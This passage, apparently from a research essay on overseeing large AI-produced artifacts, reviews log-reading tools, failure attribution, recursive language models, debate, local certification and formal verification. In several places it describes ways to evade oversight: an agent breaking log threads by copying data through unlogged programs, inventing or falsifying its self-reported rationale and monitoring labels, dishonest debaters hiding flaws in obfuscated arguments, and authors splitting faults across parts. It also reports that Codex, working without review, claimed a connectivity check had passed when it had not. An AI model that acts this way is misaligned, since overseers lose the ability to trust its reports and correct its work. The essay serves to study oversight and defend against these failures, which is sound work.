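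Fourteen researchers tried Atlas. Each submitted two research questions, and an agent worked on each question for an average of about 84 minutes. They then spent about 20 minutes reviewing one run in Atlas and the other in an ordinary workspace with a chat transcript and a document viewer. On a seven-point scale, the median rating for understanding the agent's decisions was 6.0 with Atlas and 3.8 without it, and the median for making sense of the results was 6.0 with Atlas and 4.0 without it. Median workload was 8.8 with Atlas and 12.0 without it on a 20-point scale. The transcript in the ordinary workspace listed the same rejected options, but participants often failed to find them.

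These outcomes are all self-reported. Suh and colleagues did not measure whether participants understood the runs correctly, and they acknowledge that the study doesn't establish better verification. A tidy tree could make people feel they understand a run when they have missed its worst mistake. Each participant also reviewed different runs in the two workspaces. Three participants found it easier to stay oriented in the ordinary one. I think the study is good evidence that people want this kind of structure, but weak evidence that it would help them catch faults.

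In both this study and AgentMonBench, one reader had access to the entire run. Neither tested recursive oversight, in which each branch or task has its own overseer.

### Tracing a failure to its cause

An overseer who knows that a run failed can ask which step caused the failure. Researchers usually look for the *decisive error*, which *DCFA* (2026) describes as the earliest mistake whose correction could have reversed the failure. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes this error from the step where the failure becomes visible, which may come much later, for example when the system gives a wrong final answer.

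In the survey log, the failure becomes visible in step 8. The decisive error could be step 3, where A deleted the rows. But the deletion may have been reasonable for some other analysis, in which case B was wrong to use the file without checking its contents. *ASCon* (2026) allows a failure to have several faulty agents and steps, which fits this case better than attributing the failure to one agent and one step.

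*Who Broke the System?* (2026) describes two ways for a model to search a log for the decisive error. It can read the whole log at once, or read one step at a time and stop when it has seen enough to identify the error. A model reading step by step would have little reason to stop at step 3, because it would not yet have seen how B used the file.

When Zhang and colleagues introduced this task in 2025, their best method named the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step only 14.2% of the time. One common test set, described in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026), has 184 logs of failed runs, all produced with GPT-4o, so results on it may not carry over to current agents. Newer methods often add a dependency graph, partly because, according to *DCFA*, methods that rely on a model's own reasoning get worse on long logs.

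An overseer looking for the cause of a known failure has a place to start, as did the repair agents that knew which tests had failed, but nobody will start looking if the bus report seems fine.

### Summaries of summaries

Another approach is to shorten the log without tracing its links. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes how Anthropic does this to monitor how people use models that operate a computer. The method resembles the summary tree for books, with individual interactions at the bottom level. The paper presents this as early research with room to improve.

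Such a tree works well for detecting harm that builds up through repetition. Clicking on one advertisement is harmless, but an account that does so ten thousand times may be committing fraud, and a summary of many interactions can reveal that pattern. The tree works much less well for the survey log, because a fair summary of step 3, such as "Cleaned the data", leaves out the only detail that matters.

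A user of Atlas ran into a similar problem during a week-long trial. The agent's chat summary gave the impression that an experiment had run successfully, but the tree showed that the agent had never managed to retrieve the intended dataset.

### When the log is incomplete or the agent's account is wrong

A method can link steps only if the log records them. Wang and colleagues used synthetic logs partly because they needed every tool's full input and output, and real logs with that much detail are rarely public because they contain private file paths and passwords.

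A program can detect only some of the gaps in a log. If step 3 were missing from the survey log, `clean.csv` would appear in step 6 with no recorded origin, and a program could flag it. But if A ran a script that deleted the 1,100 people, and the log recorded only "converted `survey.csv` to `clean.csv`", the graph would look complete and the thread from survey to report would seem harmless. An overseer should therefore ask for a list of files with no recorded source, but an empty list is weak evidence that the log is complete. An agent could also break a thread deliberately by copying data to a new file name with a program that the log doesn't cover.

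Inaccurate explanations cause a different problem, especially for Atlas, whose tree relies on notes the agent writes about its own decisions. The agent is instructed to list the options it deferred or ruled out, including two or three deferred options each time in some phases. Runs in the study averaged 22 deferred options, and the agent may have invented some of them to fill the list. The recorded reason for rejecting an option may also not be the real one. Two participants looked for the reasoning behind a branch and found only the choice.

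In July 2026, Anthropic presented case studies in which frontier models misbehaved, for example by falsifying labels used for AI monitoring. A false label, like a misleading description of a code change, could lead software to group a harmful step under a harmless task.

Tool records are useful for checking an agent's claims. Sun and colleagues also connected their graph to OpenAI's coding agent Codex and added checklists for reviewing its work. In one trial, Codex had to speed up a program and then confirm that it could still reach an outside service. Codex reported that the check had passed when it worked without the review, but with the review it inspected the records, found that the program had reused a stored response instead of making a live request, and told the user that the connection was still unverified. The researchers ran each of the five cases only once with the review and once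 without, and the checklists may have helped as much as the graph.

Their annotators treated a tool call without a successful result as proof only that the agent attempted something, and overseers would do well to follow the same rule. More generally, software should build the threads from records that the agent can't edit, and attach the agent's explanations as claims for the overseer to check. This works for actions but not for options that the agent considered and never tried, because they leave no tool record and the only evidence of them is the agent's own account.

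## Can one model read the whole thing instead?

Many of the problems so far come from dividing the work, so the obvious alternative is to give the whole artifact to one model. A model that reads the entire launch plan sees both bookings of the test laboratory. Nobody has to guess which parts belong together, and no detail gets lost on the way up a tree. In the plan with 81 parts, one reader with a large enough view limit could replace the 90 overseers needed to cover every pair.

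Many artifacts are now small enough for one model to read in full. The model that summarized books in 2021 could take in 2,048 tokens at once, while some current models accept a million or more. The first Harry Potter book is about 100,000 tokens long (Sandlund, 2026, *Trained Agentic Context Management*), and even the longest log in AgentMonBench, at 326,000 tokens, would fit. But replacing oversight in parts with a single reading works only if the model can weigh everything it takes in.

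### Finding one fact and combining many

Developers have often tested models on long inputs by hiding a sentence in the text and asking the model to find it. Good models nearly always succeed. But in Chroma's *Context Rot*, 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, became less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks.

Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues (2025), in *Oolong*, built a test in which nearly every line matters. They took short texts that are easy to classify, such as messages that either are or aren't spam, and joined up to thousands of them into one document, each with a date and a user number but no label. The model then has to say which label is most common, for example, or how the mix changed after a certain date. If the answer is a number, being off by one earns 0.75 points and being off by four earns 0.32. These are some of the scores, out of 100, by input length in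 tokens:

| Model | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91 | 88 | 82 | 71 | 62 |
| GPT-5 | 86 | 84 | 76 | 61 | 46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74 | 63 | 56 | 50 | 48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88 | 70 | 57 | 37 | 25 |
| GPT-5.2 | 62 | 54 | 47 | 35 | 23 |

Sandlund gave the newer GPT-5.4 both kinds of task. On RULER, which mostly tests finding facts, it scored 95 at both 10,000 and 320,000 tokens. On OOLONG, its score fell from 72 to 48. Sandlund used only 30 OOLONG questions at each length, so the individual scores are rough, but the contrast is clear. But Gemini's score at 128K tokens rose from 25 to 62 in one generation, and the strongest models today may well hold up over much longer inputs.

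Classifying the items isn't the main difficulty, since the scores of four models rose by only 0.8 to 10.9 points when Bertsch and colleagues printed the correct label beside every item. Models lost some points by giving no answer. At 256K tokens, Gemini 3 Pro ran out of room to reason on 45% of the questions, and GPT-5.2 attempted only 32% of them. An overseer can see that an answer is missing, but can't tell that a total is wrong just by looking at it.

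Models also have trouble following changes. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 on inputs of 512K tokens. In one task, the model reads some code files and a long series of edits, then writes out a few lines as they stand after all the edits. In another, it tracks balls under cups as the cups are swapped. The models were close to perfect at recalling facts, but on the cup task and two similar puzzles they often did no better than a simple guess. The researchers had told them not to use code. Using code would have made the cup task easy, but it is less help to an overseer who must follow how fifty edits changed the meaning of a contract.

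The difficulty of the task matters as well as the length of the text. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), leading models did well on the easier versions of tasks with about 128K tokens, but their scores collapsed as the tasks became harder. So a model has no single view limit. It might handle a million tokens when asked where a program stores passwords, but far fewer when asked whether any two of the program's rules conflict.

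Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) pose the most direct challenge to whole reading in *Recursive Language Models*. They wrote 20 questions about pairs of entries in an OOLONG document of only 32K tokens. One asks for every pair of users in which one user has at least two questions with numeric answers, and the other has at least one about a location and one about a person. GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100 with the whole text in view, so a model can see both ends of a link without connecting them. But the test exaggerates the problem for an overseer, who usually needs only the few pairs that clash. The test requires the model to write out every qualifying pair, and in one run a model counted 131 qualifying users, which makes 8,515 pairs.

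### A model that chooses what to read

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab propose a middle course, in which the model never receives the whole input. Suppose an overseer wants to know whether any function in a codebase of 2,000 files passes unchecked text to the database. A recursive language model would work roughly like this:

1. The system stores the codebase as a variable in a programming environment. The main model receives the question, the length of the codebase and instructions for accessing it.
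2. The model writes code to look around, perhaps printing the list of files and searching for database commands. The system runs the code but shows the model only a shortened version of what it prints.
3. The search finds 40 files. The model writes a loop that gives each file to another model call and asks whether the function checks its text first. The answers go into a new variable, so they don't fill up the main model's memory.
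4. The model prints the doubtful answers, follows them into other files and repeats the process as often as it needs to.
5. When it puts an answer in a variable called Final, the system returns that answer.

A model with room for 272,000 tokens can run about 136 rounds if each round adds 2,000 tokens. A single round can start thousands of calls. At a recursion depth of 1, those calls go to ordinary models. At greater depths, each called model gets its own environment and can split its piece again.

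The usual alternative for long inputs is *compaction*, in which the system summarizes what the model has read whenever its memory fills up. This assumes that some early details no longer matter, and the booking of the test laboratory is just the kind of detail that would disappear. Zhang and colleagues compared these methods using GPT-5, with the smaller GPT-5-mini answering the recursive calls:

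| Method | Questions about codebases (23K–4.2M tokens) | Research in 1,000 documents (6M–11M) | OOLONG (131K) | OOLONG pairs (32K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole input | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Compaction | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| Coding agent with the input in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive model without calls (depth 0) | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Recursive model, depth 1 | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
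| Recursive model, depth 3 | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

The whole-input scores in the first two columns are low partly because many inputs were too long for GPT-5, so the scores are weak evidence of how well it reads a codebase that fits. On these two tasks, most of the gain came from keeping the input outside the model and letting it search. An ordinary coding agent did this just as well. OpenAI's code reviewer also improved when it could search the whole repository. Calling additional models helped mainly on the OOLONG tasks, which require interpreting every line.

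On OOLONG, the recursive model at depth 1 cost $0.43 per question, compared with $0.14 for reading the whole input. Across the tests, its typical run cost less than reading the whole input, but a few runs in which it struggled raised its average cost.

It can also fail in odd ways. On one question about pairs, the open model Qwen3-Coder had stored its answer in a variable after the first round. It then recomputed the answer five times and wrote out a wrong one instead of using the stored result. On another task it made a separate call for every line. Performance also depended heavily on how the model first split the input, although the model often recovered from a bad split.

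### Later tests and training

*Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026), an independent replication with two other models, reports mixed results. On OOLONG, DeepSeek v3.2 rose from 0 to 42.1 at depth 1, but Kimi K2, which was already good at reading the whole input, fell from 86.6 to 60.0. Both did worse at depth 2. Recursion also hurt on the simple task of finding a hidden fact, where DeepSeek dropped from 100 to 85 at depth 1 and 70 at depth 2. Asked for the "magic numbers" in a text, it once listed constants from nuclear physics. Its average time on the task rose from 3.6 seconds without recursion to 89 at depth 1 and 345 at depth 2.

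Each of these scores comes from one run of 20 questions. DeepSeek's 0 is also misleading, because Wang found that the model had worked out answers but hadn't put them in the required format. Its large gain may therefore come mostly from better formatting. Kimi's result is a better warning, since these inputs had at most about 65,000 tokens and a capable model could simply read them.

Training seems to help a good deal. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, found that recursive models trained on short tasks could handle versions 2 to 64 times as long, since each call still received a kind of piece it could handle. On eight hard tests using Qwen3.8-27B, the average score was 30.5 for reading the whole input, 34.9 for an ordinary coding agent and 46.1 for an untrained recursive model. Training the recursive model on made-up tasks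 raised its score to 58.5. However, the researchers designed those tasks to suit the kinds of problem in the tests, and an overseer won't always know what kind of problem to prepare for.

Recursion sometimes scored lower than reading the whole input. On a test with inputs of about 31,000 tokens, reading the whole input scored 58.2, while the untrained recursive model scored 53.1. A weaker model, Qwen3-30B, averaged 15.3 with recursion and 22.6 without it.

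Sandlund tried a much smaller view limit, with a small model that could read only 8,000 tokens at a time but could hand tasks to fresh copies of itself. Sandlund trained it to keep halving the text when order didn't matter, and to pass a running record from one copy to the next when it did. On 320,000-token documents, it scored 47.0 on OOLONG, almost the same as the 47.9 that GPT-5.4 got from reading everything, but it scored lower than GPT-5.4 on shorter documents. On RULER it found every hidden fact at every length, but when it had to pick out the most common words, its score fell from 100 at 10,000 tokens to 18 at 320,000.

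As with the search for the second-smallest number, the hard part was teaching the model what the copies should report. For example, if the question is how many sections have more sentences with a name than without one, a copy that sees half a section has to report both counts. Models that hadn't been trained on this task were bad at planning what to report. Claude Opus 4.6 did somewhat better than the others, but it built such large trees of copies that it used up $300 on a 100-question test, and it still overcounted.

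### Search compared with a fixed hierarchy

Systems like RAPTOR and GraphRAG group passages before anyone asks a question, whereas a recursive language model groups them afterward and can revise the grouping. This is an advantage for work like the web shop's code, which can be arranged in several equally good ways.

A fixed tree has advantages too. A model reads every passage at least once while building it, and can then reuse the tree for many later questions. Zhang and colleagues didn't include such a tree in their comparison, so it's hard to say how much the flexibility improves accuracy. The closest method they tested is compaction, which also relies on summaries and scored ten points lower than the depth-1 recursive model on OOLONG.

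Search can also do worse than plain reading. Bertsch and colleagues made a second version of OOLONG from transcripts of a role-playing game. The transcripts mix play with jokes and arguments about rules, much as a shared log mixes several agents' steps. A typical question is how many dice rolls or spells there were. When GPT-5 ran as a simple agent that could search the transcripts and run code for up to five steps, it scored 16 to 18 points lower than when it read them in full. A better search agent might close this gap, but a search for "roll" won't find every roll if players describe some in other words.

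The bus route survey shows how the three methods differ. A model that reads the whole log sees both the deletion of 1,100 people from the data and the final 63%, but still has to connect them. A summary tree also reads the deletion, but probably reduces it to "cleaned the data" in the summary it passes up. A recursive model that starts from the question "where does the 63% come from?" can search for the number, find `clean.csv` and trace it back to the deletion. If the question is instead "is anything wrong with this log?", it has no obvious word to search for.

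An overseer can get some of the tree's coverage by having the recursive model go through every part with a fixed list of questions. It could also go through every pair of parts, but 1,000 files make 499,500 pairs, which would cost about $5,000 at one cent each. It's more practical to have a program pick out pairs that share a name or a file, though this may miss links between parts that share neither.

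### What better reading doesn't solve

Someone still has to decide whether to believe the model's verdict. If a model reads a million tokens and reports no serious problems, a person would have to read a great deal to check this. A recursive run is easier to check because it leaves a record of the code, the passages and the answers. A person reading the record can see which files the model never opened, and would have noticed that Qwen3-Coder's final answer wasn't the one it had stored. But the record is another agent log, and it can be long. In the tests by Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, untrained recursive models averaged 87 calls per task with one underlying model and 697 with another.

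Some artifacts will also stay larger than any model's input. Sandlund estimates that the Linux kernel's source code is about 300 million tokens, and also mentions that OpenAI used 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. If each agent in a team that size left a log of 100,000 tokens, the logs would total a billion tokens. A recursive model can store that much text, but reading all of it closely would take a lot of compute.

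The hardest problem is deciding what to ask. In one of the document searches by Zhang and colleagues, the model had to find the winner of a beauty pageant at a town festival named after a stew. It searched 1,000 documents for words from the question, such as "festival", and for names it had guessed, such as the Philippine province La Union. One document had the answer, and the search cost eight cents. The search was cheap because the model could ignore nearly everything else, but ignoring that much is risky when a fault could be anywhere.

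Of the eight tests, CTC-Bench is probably the closest to open-ended oversight. Its tasks include finding outliers, contradictions and missing items. Qwen3.8-27B scored 7.9 when it read the whole input, 19.1 as an untrained recursive model and 39.8 as a trained one. Even in these tasks, the model is told what kind of fault to look for. A model can work through a long checklist, but it would reliably catch the 1,100 missing people only if somebody had thought to include a check for people dropped from the data.

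## Can the author of the work be required to supply the structure?

An author usually knows things about the work's structure that an overseer would have to rediscover. Whoever wrote `IREC = 0` knew what the line was for, and an AI agent that has just written a launch plan may know which steps need the laboratory. So instead of searching for a good split, an overseer could refuse any work that arrives without one. Plans with causal links already work this way, since the planner lists the links and a program checks them.

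The overseer can't accept the author's split without checking it, because an author whose work is faulty could supply a split that makes it look sound. The structure must be one that good work can have and bad work can't, and the overseer must be able to check it without reading everything.

### Debate over a tree of claims

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training AI systems through debate. In the recursive version, one model, Alice, makes a claim and splits it into subclaims that together imply it. Another model, Bob, picks the subclaim that looks weakest, and Alice splits that one in turn. They repeat this until a person can judge the remaining claim directly. Ought's judges had to rate every step of a claim tree, but in this version the person rates only one. If every claim has ten subclaims, six rounds are enough to reach any of a million claims at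 the bottom of the tree.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could work for a large pull request. Bob claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. Alice traces the function step by step, and Bob disputes one step, a call to a library. Alice cites the library's documentation, and Bob replies that the company's servers run a different version. The judge then only has to check which version the servers run.

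Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), tested debate by having people argue about physics problems, and found ways to stop several tricks. For example, a dishonest debater could make a vague statement and later choose whichever meaning was convenient. With AI debaters, the opponent could question a saved copy of the debater that doesn't know which branch is in dispute, so the copy has to commit to one meaning. A dishonest debater could also offer true subclaims that don't support the conclusion, leaving a gap like those that Ought's judges overlooked, so the opponent may challenge the step from the subclaims to the conclusion. Barnes and Christiano also found one trick that they couldn't stop.

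### Faults that nobody can locate

In an *obfuscated argument*, both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither can find the faulty step. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a large number that is easy to prove composite but extremely hard to factor. A dishonest debater claims that it has no factors, because there are none below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these subclaims is false, but can't tell which without knowing where the factors are. Splitting the subclaims further raises the same difficulty.

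They also give a method from formal logic for defending a false claim F. The debater picks a statement B that nobody can settle, and splits F into "B implies F" and "if B implies F, then F". Exactly one of these is false, and which one depends on whether B is true. The debater can split both in the same way, using new statements. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, only one of which is false.

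Suppose an argument has 100 steps that must all hold, and each is 99% likely to hold. If the steps are independent, the chance that they all hold is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If they all depend on the same doubtful assumption and fail together, the chance is 99%. If the author has made exactly one step false, with no clue to which, each step is still 99% likely to hold, but the chance that they all hold is zero. An overseer who knows only how likely each step is to hold can't tell these cases apart. Checking ten random steps would miss a single false one 90% of the time.

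The honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong and that there must be a mistake somewhere. A dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument, so the judge can't rely on this objection. In the physics debates, judges often had to be at least 99% confident about a small claim to side with the honest debater, and Barnes and Christiano thought this requirement was probably unreasonable.

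They didn't think the RSA example would defeat debate in practice, since a judge might learn to distrust arguments that depend on factoring. The physics arguments worried them more, because honest ones were also long and could fail at any of many steps. However, they hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. They concluded that we can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search for a single flaw, or robust enough that it is wrong only if it has many flaws. They expected iterated amplification to have the same problem, because splitting a question can produce subquestions that the model can't answer.

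Claims about codebases often have this form even when nobody is trying to deceive. "This program has no security hole" might split into 2,000 claims, one for each file, that the file has none, plus claims about how the files interact. If there is one hole, nearly all of these claims are true, and the author may not know which one is false.

### Asking for probabilities

One way to avoid the problem is to make Alice write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) studies such a debate, in which Alice states a probability at each step of a computation and Bob can stop her at the first one he disputes. The judge then checks only that step. But for a large pull request, Alice would have to document why every piece of code works. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument that is short for an AI can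 be far too long to write out in steps that people can judge.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues change what Bob has to do:

1. Alice gives an answer and splits it into subclaims.
2. Bob estimates how likely the subclaims are to be true, including how likely they are to be true together.
3. Alice picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. Alice splits that subclaim, and they repeat the process.
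5. At the bottom, a person judges the last claim. Alice earns more the further Bob's estimate was from the truth, provided that she named the right direction.

Alice also earns rewards in earlier rounds for catching Bob in inconsistent estimates. Bob no longer has to find the fault. If one unknown step out of 100 is false, he can say that each is 99% likely to be true and that one of them is wrong. Alice can't do much better by pointing to any particular step, since Bob's estimate for a true step is off by only one percentage point.

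The drawback is that Bob can use the same tactic against a correct argument. He can express a 1% doubt about each of 100 sound steps and conclude that the whole argument fails. To rule this out, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require the split to be *stable*. Suppose each subclaim's answer changes from the truth with a probability of at most ε. The split is ρ-stable if, for every ε and however the changes are correlated,

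P(the main answer changes) ≤ ρ × ε

Roughly, ρ counts the separate ways in which a fault could overturn the verdict. If two thirds of studies support a drug and the majority decides, a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to change the result, so ρ is 4. If 100 parts must all be sound, any one of them can overturn the verdict, so ρ is 100. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ^d, where *d* is the number of levels:

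| What the claim depends on | ρ | ρ^d for three levels |
|---|---|---|
| A majority of studies, with two thirds in favor | 4 | 64 |
| 100 passing tests, any 80 of which would be enough | 4.8 | 108 |
| 100 parts that must all be sound | 100 | 1,000,000 |

In the last row, debate saves nothing over checking all million leaves. Splitting each claim into two parts doesn't help either, because it lowers ρ to 2 but takes seven levels to reach 128 parts, and 2^7 is 128. Alice also can't make very wide splits, because the proven limit on Bob's computation grows exponentially with the number of subclaims at each level.

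Tightly linked artifacts will often resemble the last row. One double booking can make a launch plan fail, and one function can make a program leak passwords. Alice could sometimes restate her case in a more stable form, such as many overlapping tests of the same behavior. Such tests are reasonable evidence that a program usually sorts correctly, but weaker evidence that it never leaks a password, since one input is enough to cause a leak.

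The method is still safe to use on an unstable argument, in the sense that an honest Bob can win on average if the argument is false. But it will reject correct work when the author can't find a stable way to defend it. An overseer can accept this if the author can revise the work, but some correct work may never pass.

### Later results on debate

Three of its authors found and corrected an error in how the first version of the main theorem defined stability. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) has since simplified the method. Alice now states which subclaims are true, and Bob either shows that her split is too sensitive, in which case she loses, or picks a subclaim at random from a suitable distribution. If Alice says that two thirds of papers support a claim when at most half do, she must misdescribe at least a quarter of the papers she cites, so Bob catches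 her at least a quarter of the time and can repeat the debate. If she says that 50 of 99 papers support it, one error could reverse the majority, so Bob can object to the split.

This version works for each individual question, while the earlier guarantee held only on average. Honesty is also the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does. But Li and colleagues proved that rules that treat human judgment as a black box, using people's answers but assuming nothing about how they reach them, need about ρ^d questions to the human judge. So better rules alone won't be enough for a claim that depends on every one of a million parts. The judgments must also have some further structure that the method can use.

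Experiments have had mixed results. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play prover-estimator games, and the models settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no information. Ordinary training may therefore not find a good strategy even when one exists. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found that debate on code, logic and mathematics helped a weaker judge more than consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer, but only when the judge was capable enough. One successful pairing had Claude Opus 4.6 as the debater and Opus 4.5 as the judge, a much smaller gap in capability than the one between a person and a team of a thousand agents.

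### Labels that neighbors can check

Some global properties are easy to check in parts if the author adds the right labels. *What can be certified compactly?* (2022) precisely defines one such scheme, called *local certification*. A checker at each point of a network sees only its own label and those of its neighbors. If the property holds, some set of labels must make every checker accept. If it doesn't, at least one checker must reject, whatever labels a dishonest author supplies.

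Suppose a company has a million connected servers, and each should pass its alarms to one neighbor until they reach a central server. No single checker can see whether the routes form a loop. *A hierarchy of local decision* (2016) gives the standard solution for this structure, called a spanning tree. The work's author labels each server with the name of the central server and the number of steps to it. Each checker confirms that its server's label gives the same center as the neighbors' labels, and that its step count is one higher than that of the server it passes alarms to. Only the named center may have a step count of zero.

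False labels fail the check on at least one server. Around a loop, the distance to the center would have to fall at every step and yet return to its starting value, which is impossible. If the network had two centers, some pair of neighbors would have labels naming different ones. Twenty bits are enough to number a million servers, so each label needs only about 40 bits, 20 for the center and 20 for the distance. Label size grows with the logarithm of the number of servers, *n*, and *Hierarchies* (2013) proves that labels must grow at least this fast to check whether a network is a tree.

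A larger view limit also allows shorter labels, as *Redundancy in Distributed Proofs* (2018) shows for spanning trees. Certifying that a spanning tree has the minimum total weight is harder, and needs labels on the order of log² *n*.

Other properties need enormous labels. Suppose each server must shut down for maintenance on one of three nights, and no two neighbors may choose the same night. To prove that a timetable exists, the author can give each server a two-bit label for its night, which neighbors then compare. But in 2011, Mika Göös and Jukka Suomela showed that proving no such timetable exists can require labels of nearly *n*² bits, almost as large as a map of the whole network. Many of an overseer's questions also require proof that something doesn't exist, such as an input that leaks a password.

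Local certification also assumes that every checker works perfectly and that somebody will notice if only one objects. *Error-Sensitive Proof-Labeling Schemes* (2017) looks for labels that make more checkers object when the structure has more errors. This is impossible for spanning trees if each server records only where it sends alarms, but possible if each lists all its neighbors in the tree. So a small change in format can make a bad fault harder to miss. But no label helps with a connection that is missing from the network's description, and hidden connections are the main problem with codebases and plans.

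### Contracts between parts of a program

Programmers can attach *contracts* to functions, as some planning systems do to sub-plans. For the function that inserts text into a database command, the contract would require the text to have been checked already. One overseer can then judge the function on that assumption, while the overseers of the forty files that call it each confirm that their file passes only checked text. This method, called *assume-guarantee reasoning*, replaces one question about the whole program with many local ones.

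The assumptions mustn't support each other in a circle. For example, a login page might be designed on the assumption that the network gateway has checked the user's identity, and the gateway on the assumption that the login page will do it. Each part meets its contract if the other does, but neither checks the user's identity. Putting the guarantees in order can prevent this, as the distances did for the servers, by letting each guarantee depend only on those already established.

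Contracts can cover links that are easy to miss. Category Labs' *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a blockchain in which one component accepts transactions and another executes them later. An account might have enough money when its transaction is accepted but not when it is executed. The company proved that if the first component accepts a transaction, the account can pay at least the fees when the second executes it. This proof took four person-weeks in July 2025, mostly before AI agents were good at such proofs, and the company now expects agents could do over 95% of the work.

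Models can also write contracts for existing code. In Galois' *Escaping Isla Nublar*, a language model writes a contract for how a function uses memory. A tool then runs the function from starting states that satisfy the contract and looks for violations. If the tool finds one, the model revises the contract. The tool tests the contract but doesn't prove it, so it can miss rare cases.

Contracts are most useful when the author designs the program around them. If every payment must go through one small module that enforces a spending limit, overseers don't need to check the other 2,000 files for payments above the limit. They still need to confirm that the program has no other route to the bank, and the operating system can help block such routes.

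### Proofs that a computer checks

A machine-checked proof is the strictest structure that an overseer can demand. The author writes the proof in a formal language, and a small program checks every step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this suits language models well, because the checker rejects any nonsense they invent. Nobody has to guess which of 100 uncertain steps is wrong, because the checker is reliable and fast enough to check them all.

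This now works on a very large scale. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes a team of agents that completed a formal proof in under two weeks, using a graph of the intermediate theorems they had to prove. The proof is 13 million lines long (Udinmwen, 2026, *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code*). If each line had a one-in-a-million chance of containing an unnoticed error, the proof would almost certainly have one. But the proof checker Lean checked all of it, and another program confirmed that the final statement matched the standard one. Each theorem's statement was a complete interface, so other agents could use the theorem without reading its proof.

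Software has traditionally taken too much work to verify like this. According to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), the proofs for CompCert, a verified compiler, have eight times as many lines as the compiler itself. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

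The project started from *fuzz tests*, small programs that feed a library large numbers of automatically generated inputs and check for crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved, for 239 of these programs, that no input under 64 megabytes causes a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check written into the code). The proofs cover the compiled programs in a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. They rule out crashes for every input under the size limit, not only the inputs tested, and claims that something doesn't exist are difficult to establish. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

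The proofs don't cover parts of a library that the test program never reaches, and they don't show that the library's answers are right. A library that accepted expired security certificates could pass, because accepting one doesn't crash anything. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) studies such *logic bugs*, which break a program's unwritten rules and rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. It tested four ways of finding them with language models, and the simplest worked best.

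A stronger specification can cover some of these bugs. The Russian news site OpenNET (2026) reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression program, follows its published standard. But most software has no such standard. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part is deciding what to prove and how to model the system. If the specification for the bus survey required only that the percentage match the rows in `clean.csv`, even a perfect proof would not reveal that 1,100 people were missing.

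Faults can also lie in the software beneath the verified code. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzz testing a verified version of zlib. In 105 million runs, the tests found no memory errors in the verified program's own code, and the two bugs found were outside what the proofs covered (quoted in jmason.ie, 2026). One was in the Lean software that the program ran on. Proving things about the compiled program reduces this risk. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof that covers a whole program on the widely used x86 processors, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

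### What the requirement costs

*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that the proofs for the 123 libraries came to 180 million lines. AI labor can make proofs on this scale affordable, but checkable designs may also perform worse. A program that looks up a user's permissions before every action is easier to verify than one that stores them in several places, but it may be slower. Developers under competitive pressure might then choose the faster design and skip the proof. It would be more realistic to require a checkable structure only where a failure would be serious, such as in payments or access to weapons laboratories, and to accept ordinary review elsewhere.

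Some good decisions also have no argument that an outsider can check. Barnes and Christiano note that experts are often justified in being 90% confident without being able to write down reasons that a layperson could verify step by step. An engineer who has seen many similar designs fail may sense that a new one will be fragile. An overseer who accepted only explicit arguments would lose the benefit of such judgment, and might push a model to invent an argument for a choice it had made on other grounds.

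The author also decides what each overseer won't see. A dishonest author could divide a fault between parts, as with the flaw spread over several code changes, and an honest one could take a link for granted and leave it off the list. So overseers should check the listed links against the code or the tool records. They can also check some of the work using a second split that the author doesn't know in advance.
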